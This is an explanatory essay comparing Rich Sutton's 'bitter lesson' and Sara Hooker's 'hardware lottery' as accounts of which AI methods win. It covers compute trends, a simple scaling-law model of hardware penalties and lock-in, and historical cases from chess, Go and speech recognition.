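# The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery: two explanations of which AI methods win

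## The two explanations and the terms they use

The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery are two explanations of why some methods in artificial intelligence (AI) succeed while others fade. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton claimed that general methods that exploit growing computation win in the long run over methods that build in human knowledge. Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

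Sutton and Hooker both try to explain why some AI methods succeed and others don't. Sutton attributes success to a method's ability to use more computation, while Hooker attributes it to how well the method fits the hardware of its time. Readers need to know a few terms to follow either argument.

### Computation, chips and networks

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a sense of scale, the European Union's AI Act singles out models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, as Hooker notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

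An ordinary computer's central processing unit (CPU) can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but only a few at a time, and its data must travel through a narrow channel between processor and memory. An accelerator gives up some of that versatility to do a great many simple operations in parallel. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games and animation. Our World in Data, in *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), calls GPUs the primary hardware for training AI systems. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another accelerator.

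What accelerators do best is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum of products:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_k a_{ik}\, b_{kj}$$

No entry of the result depends on any other entry, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can compute thousands of entries at once.

A neural network consists largely of such multiplications. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, multiplies them by a matrix of adjustable weights, applies a simple function to the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. Training means running examples through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

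The architecture is the arrangement of these operations. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. An LSTM, the leading language architecture before the transformer, processes a sequence one step at a time, so each step must wait for the previous one to finish. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes all positions of a training text in parallel.

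Every architecture has some inductive bias, an assumption about the problem that its designers build in before the method sees any data. A convolutional network, for instance, is built on the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Symbolic AI, the mainstream of the field from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, builds in far more. Its practitioners write down facts and rules of the form "if this, then that", and the program reasons from them by logic. Much of the disagreement over Sutton's claim arises because built-in knowledge is a matter of degree, and neural networks have some too.

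### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He attributes this to a generalised form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Computation on AI chips is still getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

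Sutton says most researchers nevertheless plan as if the compute available to them were constant. With constant compute, adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system, so the choice makes sense for any single project. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a project. At Epoch AI's rate, a dollar would buy about three times as much compute after three years and about fifty times as much after ten. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Cheaper chips can explain only part of this growth. The rest has to come from buying more chips, running them for longer or using them more fully, so the extra compute that Sutton describes as arriving "inevitably" now depends heavily on decisions to spend.

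Sutton says that built-in knowledge helps at first and gives the researcher some satisfaction, but that the gains then level off and the knowledge can even hold back further progress. One reason he gives is that the world, and the contents of minds that deal with it, are endlessly complex, so no hand-made set of concepts will cover them. Another is that built-in knowledge complicates a method and makes it less able to use more computation.

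Search and learning, on the other hand, keep improving. Search means trying many possible moves or solutions and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a program based on data or its own experience. Both can use more computation without more human insight. For example, a chess program can look further ahead, and a network can grow larger or train on more examples. Sutton supports this pattern with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He advises building in only the "meta-methods" that let a system discover things for itself, and leaving out what people have already discovered.

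Sutton writes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to", and the reasons he gives are mostly about people. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they grow attached to the approach they have invested in. He made the same point years later on a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, saying that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends but in practice have been enemies. The bitter lesson is therefore partly a claim about how research communities behave, which brings it closer to Hooker's subject than its reputation suggests.

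Many readers have taken a cruder claim from the essay than it makes. Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that computation has historically beaten approaches relying on human knowledge. Sutton's text supports the soft reading. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes the hard reading as a popular belief that grew out of the essay, but argues that scale is necessary and not sufficient. Sutton accepts this, and said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that AI does need fancy algorithms, provided they scale with computation.

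Sutton's explanation has its own difficulty, though, because he gives no test for telling a general method from built-in human knowledge. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) argues that most advances came from new kinds of structure that could use compute, and only indirectly from the compute itself. On that account, no amount of compute would have let a plain 1990s-style network classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Simple recurrent networks likewise did far worse than transformers on language, even with much more compute and data. Better structure of this kind could be counted as a general method or as built-in knowledge. Sutton lists convolution among the few notions that modern vision systems retain, yet convolution is an assumption about images. His claim holds up best as a comparison between two methods, in which the one with less built-in knowledge and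 more capacity to use compute will tend to win eventually.

"Eventually" is the other weak term. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so it doesn't help researchers decide what to work on now. Nielsen thinks hybrids of domain knowledge and heavy computation often do best in the meantime. A defender of the bitter lesson can also dismiss any success for built-in knowledge as temporary, which makes the claim hard to refute. Nielsen also reports a remark by Danilo Rezende, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In parts of physics the relevant symmetries are exact, and networks that respect them can solve problems that are nearly intractable otherwise.

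Sutton does not treat the lesson as a law. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70.

### Hooker's argument

Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that gets cheaper, but Hooker's case rests on the fact that a chip runs some operations more efficiently than others. Epoch AI cautions that its price figures describe peak performance on paper, and that the performance a buyer really gets depends heavily on software support, the model's architecture and the movement of data in and out of memory. A method that fits the chips badly may therefore benefit little from the 49%.

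Hooker begins with the Anna Karenina principle, named after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families: an undertaking fails if any one of the many things it needs is deficient. An idea in AI needs the right algorithm, hardware and software. Failure is therefore weak evidence against an algorithm, because the hardware or software may be at fault. Success shows that the winning idea had all three, but not how a rival would have done with hardware and software suited to it.

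Her main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before the field accepted the approach, but CPUs were poorly suited to matrix multiplication, so researchers could not train networks with many layers on them. In the 2000s, researchers repurposed GPUs, which were developed for video games but happened to suit this kind of computation.

Some people tried to build the right chip earlier, and Hooker gives mostly economic reasons for their failure. While Moore's law held, general-purpose processors improved so quickly that a specialised design could be obsolete soon after it appeared. Hooker also estimates that a new generation of chips cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. AI researchers could not influence hardware at that price, so they treated it as fixed and worked around it.

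Hooker thinks that period has ended and that the shift to specialized hardware makes the lottery worse. As general-purpose chips improved more slowly, manufacturers turned to accelerators designed for particular operations. A chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers target workloads with proven commercial demand, above all the matrix multiplications in existing neural networks. Those networks then run faster and cheaper, while ideas that need other operations fall further behind. Her example is the capsule network, an unusual computer vision design that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on accelerators. She worries that researchers will come to prefer ideas that run well on the chips they have, perhaps without noticing.

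Events since 2020 have strengthened some of these premises and complicated others. Chips have become more expensive to design. Industry sources told Reuters in 2025 that one version of a chip for an ambitious, large-scale programme could cost $500 million, and that software and peripherals could double that cost, according to The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*. Chips have also become more specialised. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an accelerator called Jalapeño, which it says was designed from scratch to run language models and is not general-purpose. But the company also said it went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months, and that its own AI models sped up part of the work. If chip design keeps getting faster, one of the barriers in Hooker's argument will shrink, though money will still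 go first to designs that already have customers.

Software can also create a lottery. Hooker points to LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI students had to learn for much of the field's history. Both handled logical expressions well, which suited symbolic AI, but were cumbersome for neural networks. She thinks the long popularity of symbolic AI was tied to these languages. A modern counterpart is the kernel, a small program that carries out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. Specialists have carefully tuned the kernels for popular operations. Someone with a new operation may have to write a kernel or use slow code that makes the idea look worse than it is.

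To show that an idea won a hardware lottery, one has to show that it would have done worse on different hardware. Hooker concedes that this counterfactual is hard to model and that there are few data points. She sees good support for a narrower claim, that specialised hardware makes unconventional ideas harder to pursue. She says only that today's neural networks may very well be lottery winners themselves.

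### Where the two explanations conflict

Hooker accepts that compute matters. She argues that neural networks took so long to succeed because they lacked compute of a kind they could use. In 2020 she cited Sutton and the machine learning researcher Max Welling as participants in an "ongoing, open debate" about how much future algorithms will differ from deep neural networks. She added that how risky specialised chips look depends on one's position in that debate. Someone who expects progress to come from neural networks with more data and compute has good reason to build chips for them, but someone who expects it to come from a different kind of method should worry that those chips will delay it.

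Hooker answered Sutton more directly in the 2024 essay. She grants that scaling has brought persuasive gains, but denies that compute alone explains progress. Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (learned weights), easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Such cases are evidence against the hard reading of the bitter lesson. They are weaker evidence against the soft reading, partly because they compare model sizes, not the compute used to train the models, and partly because Hooker's explanation is that better architectures and training techniques get more out of each unit of compute, which is very similar to what Sutton wants algorithms to do.

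The two explanations disagree more sharply over the word "superior" in Hooker's definition. In an invented example, method A needs 100 units of arithmetic to reach some level of accuracy and keeps a chip half busy, while method B needs only 50 units but keeps the same chip a tenth busy. B does more with each operation, but A finishes in 200 units of chip time and B takes 500. Sutton judges methods by what they achieve as compute grows, and he never separates a method's merit from its fit with the machines that supply the compute. By that standard, A is more effective. Hooker would ask whether a chip designed for B would reverse the result, and if it would, A has won the hardware lottery.

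*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies this thinking to the transformer, arguing that it won in the GPU era because it turns all its computation into matrix multiplication, and extreme parallelism hides how inefficiently it learns from samples. This is an interpretation rather than a measurement, and it comes from researchers proposing a rival architecture.

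Sutton compares broad classes of methods, with search and learning on one side and built-in knowledge on the other, whereas Hooker is usually concerned with individual ideas. Both could therefore be right about whether the winner would have won on other machines. Learning might beat hand-written rules on any plausible computer, while the success of one learning architecture over another depended on the GPU. Even Hooker's main example fits Sutton's account, since the lack of suitable chips delayed the success of neural networks by decades but did not prevent it.

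The two explanations contradict each other only if hardware causes lock-in, a state in which early success attracts so much investment that rivals cannot catch up, whatever their merit. A learning method that could make better use of growing compute might then stay behind for good because nobody builds chips or writes kernels for it. Its defeat would be contingent, meaning that modest changes in earlier circumstances would have prevented it, rather than determined, meaning that it would have happened despite such changes. Hooker describes how lock-in could come about but does not claim that the field is in that state. Sutton does not discuss lock-in, although he mentions that the search program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 ran on special hardware.

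## A simple model of scaling rates and hardware fit

A little algebra shows how Sutton and Hooker could both be right, and how long badly suited chips could hold back a better method. The model below is an invented illustration, which neither of them proposed. It builds on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how a system's error falls as compute, data or size grows. For neural networks the usual formula is a power law:

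$$E = \alpha C^{-a}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $\alpha$ sets the starting level, and the scaling exponent $a$ determines how fast error falls as compute grows. $E$ is the reducible error. Even a perfect language model could not always guess the next word of a text, so researchers subtract this unavoidable error before they fit the curve.

In practice the exponents are small. With $a = 0.05$, ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. With $a = 0.10$, ten times as much compute cuts the error by 21%, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much.

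### When the faster-scaling method overtakes

Suppose method A follows this law and runs well on the available chips. Method B has a larger exponent, $b$, but suffers a hardware penalty $h$: from the same chips, it gets one useful operation for every $h$ that A gets. The two errors are

$$E_A = \alpha C^{-a}, \qquad E_B = \beta \left(\frac{C}{h}\right)^{-b}$$

B overtakes A at the compute $C^*$ where the errors are equal:

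$$\alpha C^{-a} = \beta h^{b} C^{-b} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; C^{\,b-a} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\, h^{b} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; C^* = \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{b-a}} h^{\frac{b}{b-a}}$$

If the chips suited both methods equally well, $h$ and the last factor would both be 1. The penalty therefore multiplies the crossover compute by $h^{b/(b-a)}$.

That is always more than $h$, because A keeps improving. With $h = 10$, B needs ten times as much compute as before to reach any given error. By then A has also had ten times as much, so B still trails and needs even more compute to catch up. The closer the two exponents are, the more slowly B gains on A.

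| With $a = 0.05$ and $h = 10$ | $b = 0.10$ | $b = 0.06$ |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover compute grows by a factor of | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Delay if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | about 3 years | about 10 years |
| Delay if compute grows 1.49-fold a year | about 12 years | about 35 years |
| B's extra error at the original crossover | 26% | 15% |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) takes the 4.1-fold rate, an estimate for notable AI models, from earlier work. Epoch AI estimates that growth has been 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of it to higher spending. The rate would be 1.49-fold if budgets stopped growing and only the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar continued.

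The last row of the table shows why comparing methods at a single scale can mislead. At the point where B would have caught up on better-suited chips, it is further behind when $b = 0.10$ than when $b = 0.06$, yet it catches up far sooner. When $b = 0.06$, the gap is only 15%, but if the original crossover was at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, the new one would be at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less compute than that.

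These figures are very sensitive to the exponents. Widening the gap between $a$ and $b$ from 0.01 by a quarter would shrink the million-fold delay to 100,000-fold, and narrowing it by a quarter would increase the delay to about 46 million-fold. Real estimates are sensitive too. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain by 2023 at 3,360-fold, but when they changed the gap between their fitted exponents for LSTMs and transformers by 25% either way, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A formula like this is therefore too unreliable to forecast the year in which one method will overtake another.

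### Exponents and penalties

In this model, the bitter lesson is the claim that methods with less built-in knowledge have larger exponents. If they do, and the penalty stays constant, they eventually win whatever the chips are like.

A simulation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) suggests why exponents might differ in this way. Only 10 of 1,000 possible factors affected the quantity to be predicted. An "expert" model used ten factors, nine relevant and one irrelevant. It learned quickly from little data, then levelled off because it lacked the tenth relevant factor. A flexible model that considered all 1,000 factors needed 1,500 observations to do as well as a model with exactly the right ten did with 15. Adding a standard technique that discourages the use of many factors cut this to 175, though it saved much less computation. With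 enough data, the flexible model with this technique beat the expert one. The simulation is a simple statistical problem, far removed from vision or language, but it reproduces the pattern Sutton describes.

If A levels off completely, $a$ is zero and the crossover moves only by a factor of $h$. A tenfold penalty then delays the crossover by less than two years at 4.1-fold annual growth. Chips that happened to suit hand-written rules would therefore do little to prolong their lead once the rules had stopped improving.

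If two learning architectures have equal exponents, their error curves never cross, and the ratio of their errors stays the same as compute grows. If B needs fewer operations than A but its hardware penalty outweighs the saving, B will have the higher error at every scale until someone builds a better chip or writes a better kernel for it. Hooker's claim is strongest in this case, which may be common. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture or training method barely changed the exponent, although their own fits gave exponents of 0.093 for a transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM.

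The hardware lottery argument also applies to which exponents researchers measure. Measuring one takes a series of well-tuned training runs over a wide range of compute. When compute grows a thousandfold, the difference between exponents of 0.05 and 0.06 changes the ratio of two methods' errors by only 7%, which careless tuning could easily hide. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and accept that more tuning might improve their LSTM results. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and a rival might need similar effort. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse at small scale but better at large scale, which nobody would discover without paying for large runs. Methods that suit the chips badly cost more to test, so their exponents are more likely to remain unknown.

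Error in predicting text is also an imperfect measure of what a system can do. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by ITHome, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower error after its initial training than o3, another OpenAI model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored higher on an index of capabilities (149 against 137). Later training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, can raise capability without changing the error measured after initial training. One method may therefore overtake another on one of these measures without overtaking it on the other.

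### The computation that kept getting cheaper

The model has so far treated the penalty as constant. But for some methods it grew for decades, without anyone favouring a rival, because the kind of computation that was getting cheaper changed.

Until the early 2000s, the kind of computation a program needed hardly mattered. Computers ran ordinary programs, which execute one step after another, over 50% faster each year until about 2004, and then improved much more slowly, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). The main obstacle was power, because processors with faster clocks used more electricity than was worth paying for. Clock speeds flattened around the start of 2003, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, which noted that desktop computers were running at 3.4 GHz when the earlier trend would have put them at 10 GHz.

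Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. As ACM Queue pointed out at the time, this benefits only programs whose work can proceed in several places at once. Even a small sequential part sets a limit. If a fraction $s$ of a program has to run in sequence, $N$ processors speed it up by

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

If $s$ is 1%, a thousand processors make the program only about 91 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times as fast.

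For a fully sequential method, useful computation almost stopped growing while total computation continued to rise. In the model, $h$ then rises nearly as fast as $C$, and B never overtakes A, however large its exponent. An LSTM is less limited because, although it must process each text step by step, it can work on many texts at once, and each step contains matrix multiplications. Neural networks in general gained from the change. Thompson and colleagues report that moving them to GPUs at first made them 5 to 15 times as fast, and by 2012 more than 35 times as fast.

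"Leveraging computation" has therefore meant leveraging parallel computation since the mid-2000s. Someone defending Sutton could reply that a general method can use any form of computation. That is reasonable, but it makes hardware fit part of what "general" means, and so concedes something to Hooker. How much it concedes depends on how easily the hardware could have been different. Limits on power would probably have pushed any chip industry towards parallelism, but designers had more freedom over which parallel operations to make fast.

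### When feedback ends in lock-in

The penalty can also grow because one method is ahead. As Hooker argues, the leader attracts better chips and kernels, and this raises $h$, which measures B's disadvantage relative to A. If compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and the penalty by a factor $k$, B gains on A only while

$$k < g^{(b-a)/b}$$

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year and $b = 0.10$, the penalty would have to double every year to keep B from catching up. With $b = 0.06$, the penalty would have to grow about 27% a year. If compute grew only 49% a year, these thresholds would fall to 22% and 7%. A slowdown in spending would therefore make it easier for an established method to keep its lead.

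No penalty can grow this way forever, because little is left to improve once A's kernels use nearly all of a chip's arithmetic capacity and chips contain little besides what A needs. If $h$ levels off, B still overtakes A eventually, provided someone is still training B at that scale. Lock-in is therefore more likely to come from people giving up on B than from a penalty that keeps growing.

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) is the classic account of how early accidents can settle such a contest. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the mechanism. Two technologies compete for buyers, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one and half the other, and they arrive in random order.

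As an example with invented numbers, suppose some laboratories get a value of 10 from chip X and 6 from chip Y, while for others the values are reversed. Each earlier purchase of a chip adds 1 to its value, because its software improves. At first every laboratory buys its favourite, so the lead rises and falls at random. Once X is five purchases ahead, even the laboratories that prefer Y get more from X, so everyone buys X from then on. Arthur shows that one technology is certain to take the whole market eventually. An observer who knows every payoff can calculate the odds but cannot predict the winner, which may be the technology that would have been worse if both had been developed equally.

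The result depends on benefits continuing to rise with adoption. If they stop rising, both technologies can survive. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, the two share the market. Arthur also assumes that buyers cannot wait, that their payoffs do not depend on later buyers, and that nobody owns the technologies or can set their prices.

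Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the last assumption in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from one technology and 4 from a second, which would be better if enough people adopted it. Buyers who consider only their immediate payoff choose the first. But the owner of the better technology could subsidise early buyers and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 eventual adopters, this owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements, against 1,450 for the owner of the inferior technology. An avoidable mistake can persist only if someone knows enough to choose correctly but fails to profit from that knowledge, a combination they consider rare.

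They distinguish it from two more ordinary situations. Past events may determine which of several equally good options is adopted, or people may make a choice that was sensible given what they knew but turns out badly. Neither shows that a market has failed. Their main case is home video, where Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines, which recorded for longer, outsold it within months of their launch there in 1977. Cowan (1990) offers an opposing case. Light-water nuclear reactors came to dominate the power industry largely because the US Navy had already developed them for submarines, although he says they are considered inferior to other designs.

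AI only partly meets the conditions set by Liebowitz and Margolis. Chip companies have the money to subsidise a promising alternative, and a company that knew of a much better method would have a strong incentive to back it. But architectures are often published, so a company that spends heavily to prove that B scales well may find its competitors using B a few months later. Usually nobody knows $b$ in advance either, so abandoning B could be reasonable at the time and later look like a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a later model by Cowan that is closer to this situation, in which each trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. A planner who counted the value of that information to everyone would experiment more than separate buyers do.

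Lock-in against a method with a much larger exponent therefore seems unlikely, because that method's advantage would show up at a scale somebody could afford. Lock-in is quite plausible between methods with similar exponents, though the loss from choosing the wrong one would also be smaller.

### Whether the claims can be refuted

If the power laws continue and the penalty stays constant, the method with the larger exponent must eventually win. The bitter lesson is therefore true by definition if "general method" just means one that scales well. It is an empirical claim only if it means that methods with less built-in knowledge scale better. Testing that claim requires a criterion for generality, which Sutton's essay lacks. One workable criterion would be to call a method more general if it handles more unrelated tasks without modification.

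The comparison also needs to specify the rival method and the range of problems. John D. Cook, in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI*, notes that Sutton doesn't say in his opening sentence what general methods are more effective than. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson applies to. If defenders of the lesson can choose the rival and the problem after seeing the results, no result will count against it.

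"Long run" is a little easier to define. If Sutton's "slightly longer" than a research project means five years, compute would grow about 1,200-fold at the annual rate of 4.1-fold, enough to make up a 100-fold delay but far short of a million-fold one. His own examples take longer: success in Go came 20 years after success in chess, and statistical methods took over language processing "gradually over decades". A proponent could make the claim testable by giving a range of compute instead of a date, naming two methods and a task, identifying the method with less built-in knowledge, and predicting that it has the larger exponent over that range. A larger exponent for the other method would refute the prediction, though one such failure would hardly refute a claim about a general tendency.

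Hooker's claim needs to be applied with similar discipline, since the supporters of any failed idea can blame the hardware. To justify that explanation, they would have to quantify the penalty from poor hardware fit.

The success of the transformer cannot by itself decide between the two claims, because it both scales well and suits the chips. Other observations could separate them:

- **Results per operation and per hour.** If the winning method also gets more from each operation over a wide range of compute, its victory needs no help from the hardware lottery. If it wins only when researchers count chip time or money, the hardware made the difference.
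- **A change of chip or kernel.** Hooker's account predicts that some rankings will reverse when a losing method gets suitable hardware or well-tuned software. If rankings almost never change, the penalties were too small to matter.
- **The effect of added knowledge.** Sutton's account predicts that building in knowledge improves results at small scale and reduces the exponent. If it left the exponent unchanged or raised it, that would count against him whatever the chips were like.
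- **What happens to abandoned methods.** A method that returns and wins once compute is plentiful suffered a delay, which both accounts allow. One that scales better in careful tests, and still attracts no chips or funding years later, would be evidence of lock-in.

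## Evidence from the history of AI research

Many of the people who built the systems in Sutton's four cases, and in Hooker's account of the late success of neural networks, described in detail how they built them. Their descriptions fit neither essay's explanation as well as the essays suggest.

### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Sutton attributes the win to massive, deep search and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Sutton is right about the long-run trend. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, says that early programs were designed to imitate human thinking, until a program called Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that speed might work better. The leading machines of the 1980s relied on fast hardware.

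A chess machine searches through sequences of moves and replies to some depth, then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that contains most of its chess knowledge. Deep Blue's chips could recognise about 8,000 features of a position, most of which the team created and tuned by hand, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001). One feature applied to a rook stuck behind its own pawn. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the credit it would get with nothing in its way, and this rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Grandmasters also prepared some 4,000 opening positions, and the machine used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to guide its play in openings they had not covered.

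An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then decided that the search was good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. Hsu writes that more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times as fast, but that the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead. The hardware also improved, from 216 chess chips to 480, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from knowledge and how much from speed.

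The chips also complicate Sutton's argument that built-in knowledge makes a method less able to use computation. This is true of an ordinary chess program, because every extra feature takes time to compute and leaves less time for search. Deep Blue's chips evaluated a position in about the same time however many of their features the team used, so using more knowledge did not leave less time for search. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do one chip's work on a single position. Hooker treats chess as an exception to the general failure of specialised machines in that period, because the prestige of beating a human champion attracted corporate sponsors.

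Deep Blue is good evidence that large-scale search beats attempts to do without it. It is poor evidence for leaving knowledge out.

### Go

Go gives Sutton much better support, because DeepMind removed human knowledge in stages and measured the effect. Its program AlphaGo used two neural networks to guide a search, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who would win. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained the move network on 30 million positions from human games, then improved it by having it play against itself. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

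Later versions played better on far fewer chips:

| Version | Notable result | Accelerators used in play | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Won 60 online games against professionals by January 2017 | 4 TPUs | Yes | 4,858 |
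| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | No | 5,185 |

Elo ratings measure relative playing strength, and a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. For comparison, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict the moves of human experts, as they report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The network trained on human games was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. This is the pattern Sutton describes, in which human knowledge helps early and then holds a system back. The comparison doesn't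 quite match his argument, because the weaker network learned its human knowledge from examples rather than having it written in by hand.

AlphaGo Zero still used some human knowledge. Its designers gave it the rules, its network treated the board as a 19 × 19 image, and its training relied on the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. Human design also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained different networks on the same games, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. Each gain was roughly as large as the whole improvement from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee.

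Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described the next program, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They dropped the use of rotations and reflections of the board and applied one algorithm, with almost identical settings, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40, though AlphaZero had learned from twice as many positions in each training step. It also beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-made features, winning 28 games and drawing 72. If generality means handling more tasks without modification, the more general program won both matches.

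AlphaZero examined far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, 80,000 a second compared with 70 million. Learned knowledge had replaced most of the search, and the computation had moved into training, so AlphaZero is a rather different example of the bitter lesson from Deep Blue. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated the practice games.

AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 CPU threads. AlphaZero's large network would have been much slower on Stockfish's processors, so the match tested each method together with its hardware. Today's strongest chess engines combine the two programs' approaches.

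### Speech recognition

Sutton's third case, speech recognition, begins with a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. On his account, systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical systems that did much more computation. The statistical systems used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the sounds a speaker intends. Each state has certain probabilities of producing various audible signals and of leading to various next states. A program can estimate these probabilities from recordings.

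Reddy, who led one of the competing groups, describes the competition differently in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. In 1971, the programme set a goal of building, within five years, a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and fewer than 10% errors in meaning. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met these targets in 1976 with 1,011 words and 5% errors, and ran about ten times faster than expected.

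Harpy combined parts of two earlier systems. Hearsay-I had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. When users spoke chess moves, it used the board position to reject interpretations that made no sense. Dragon, the hidden Markov system, stored all its knowledge in one network of possible pronunciations and considered every path through it, which made it more accurate than Hearsay-I but 5 to 10 times slower. Harpy kept Dragon's single network, full of hand-specified knowledge about grammar and pronunciation, but dropped the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also followed only the most promising paths, a technique called beam search. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* attributes Harpy's win to beam search.

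Harpy, the winner, was neither purely statistical nor the system that used the most computation. Reddy cites the project as a rare case in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate, and Sutton draws almost the opposite lesson from it. Harpy's classification is disputable, though. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups it with the hidden Markov systems because it relied on one simple model instead of many cooperating modules. Sutton's account would be easier to defend if he had said that Harpy's structure resembled that of later statistical systems.

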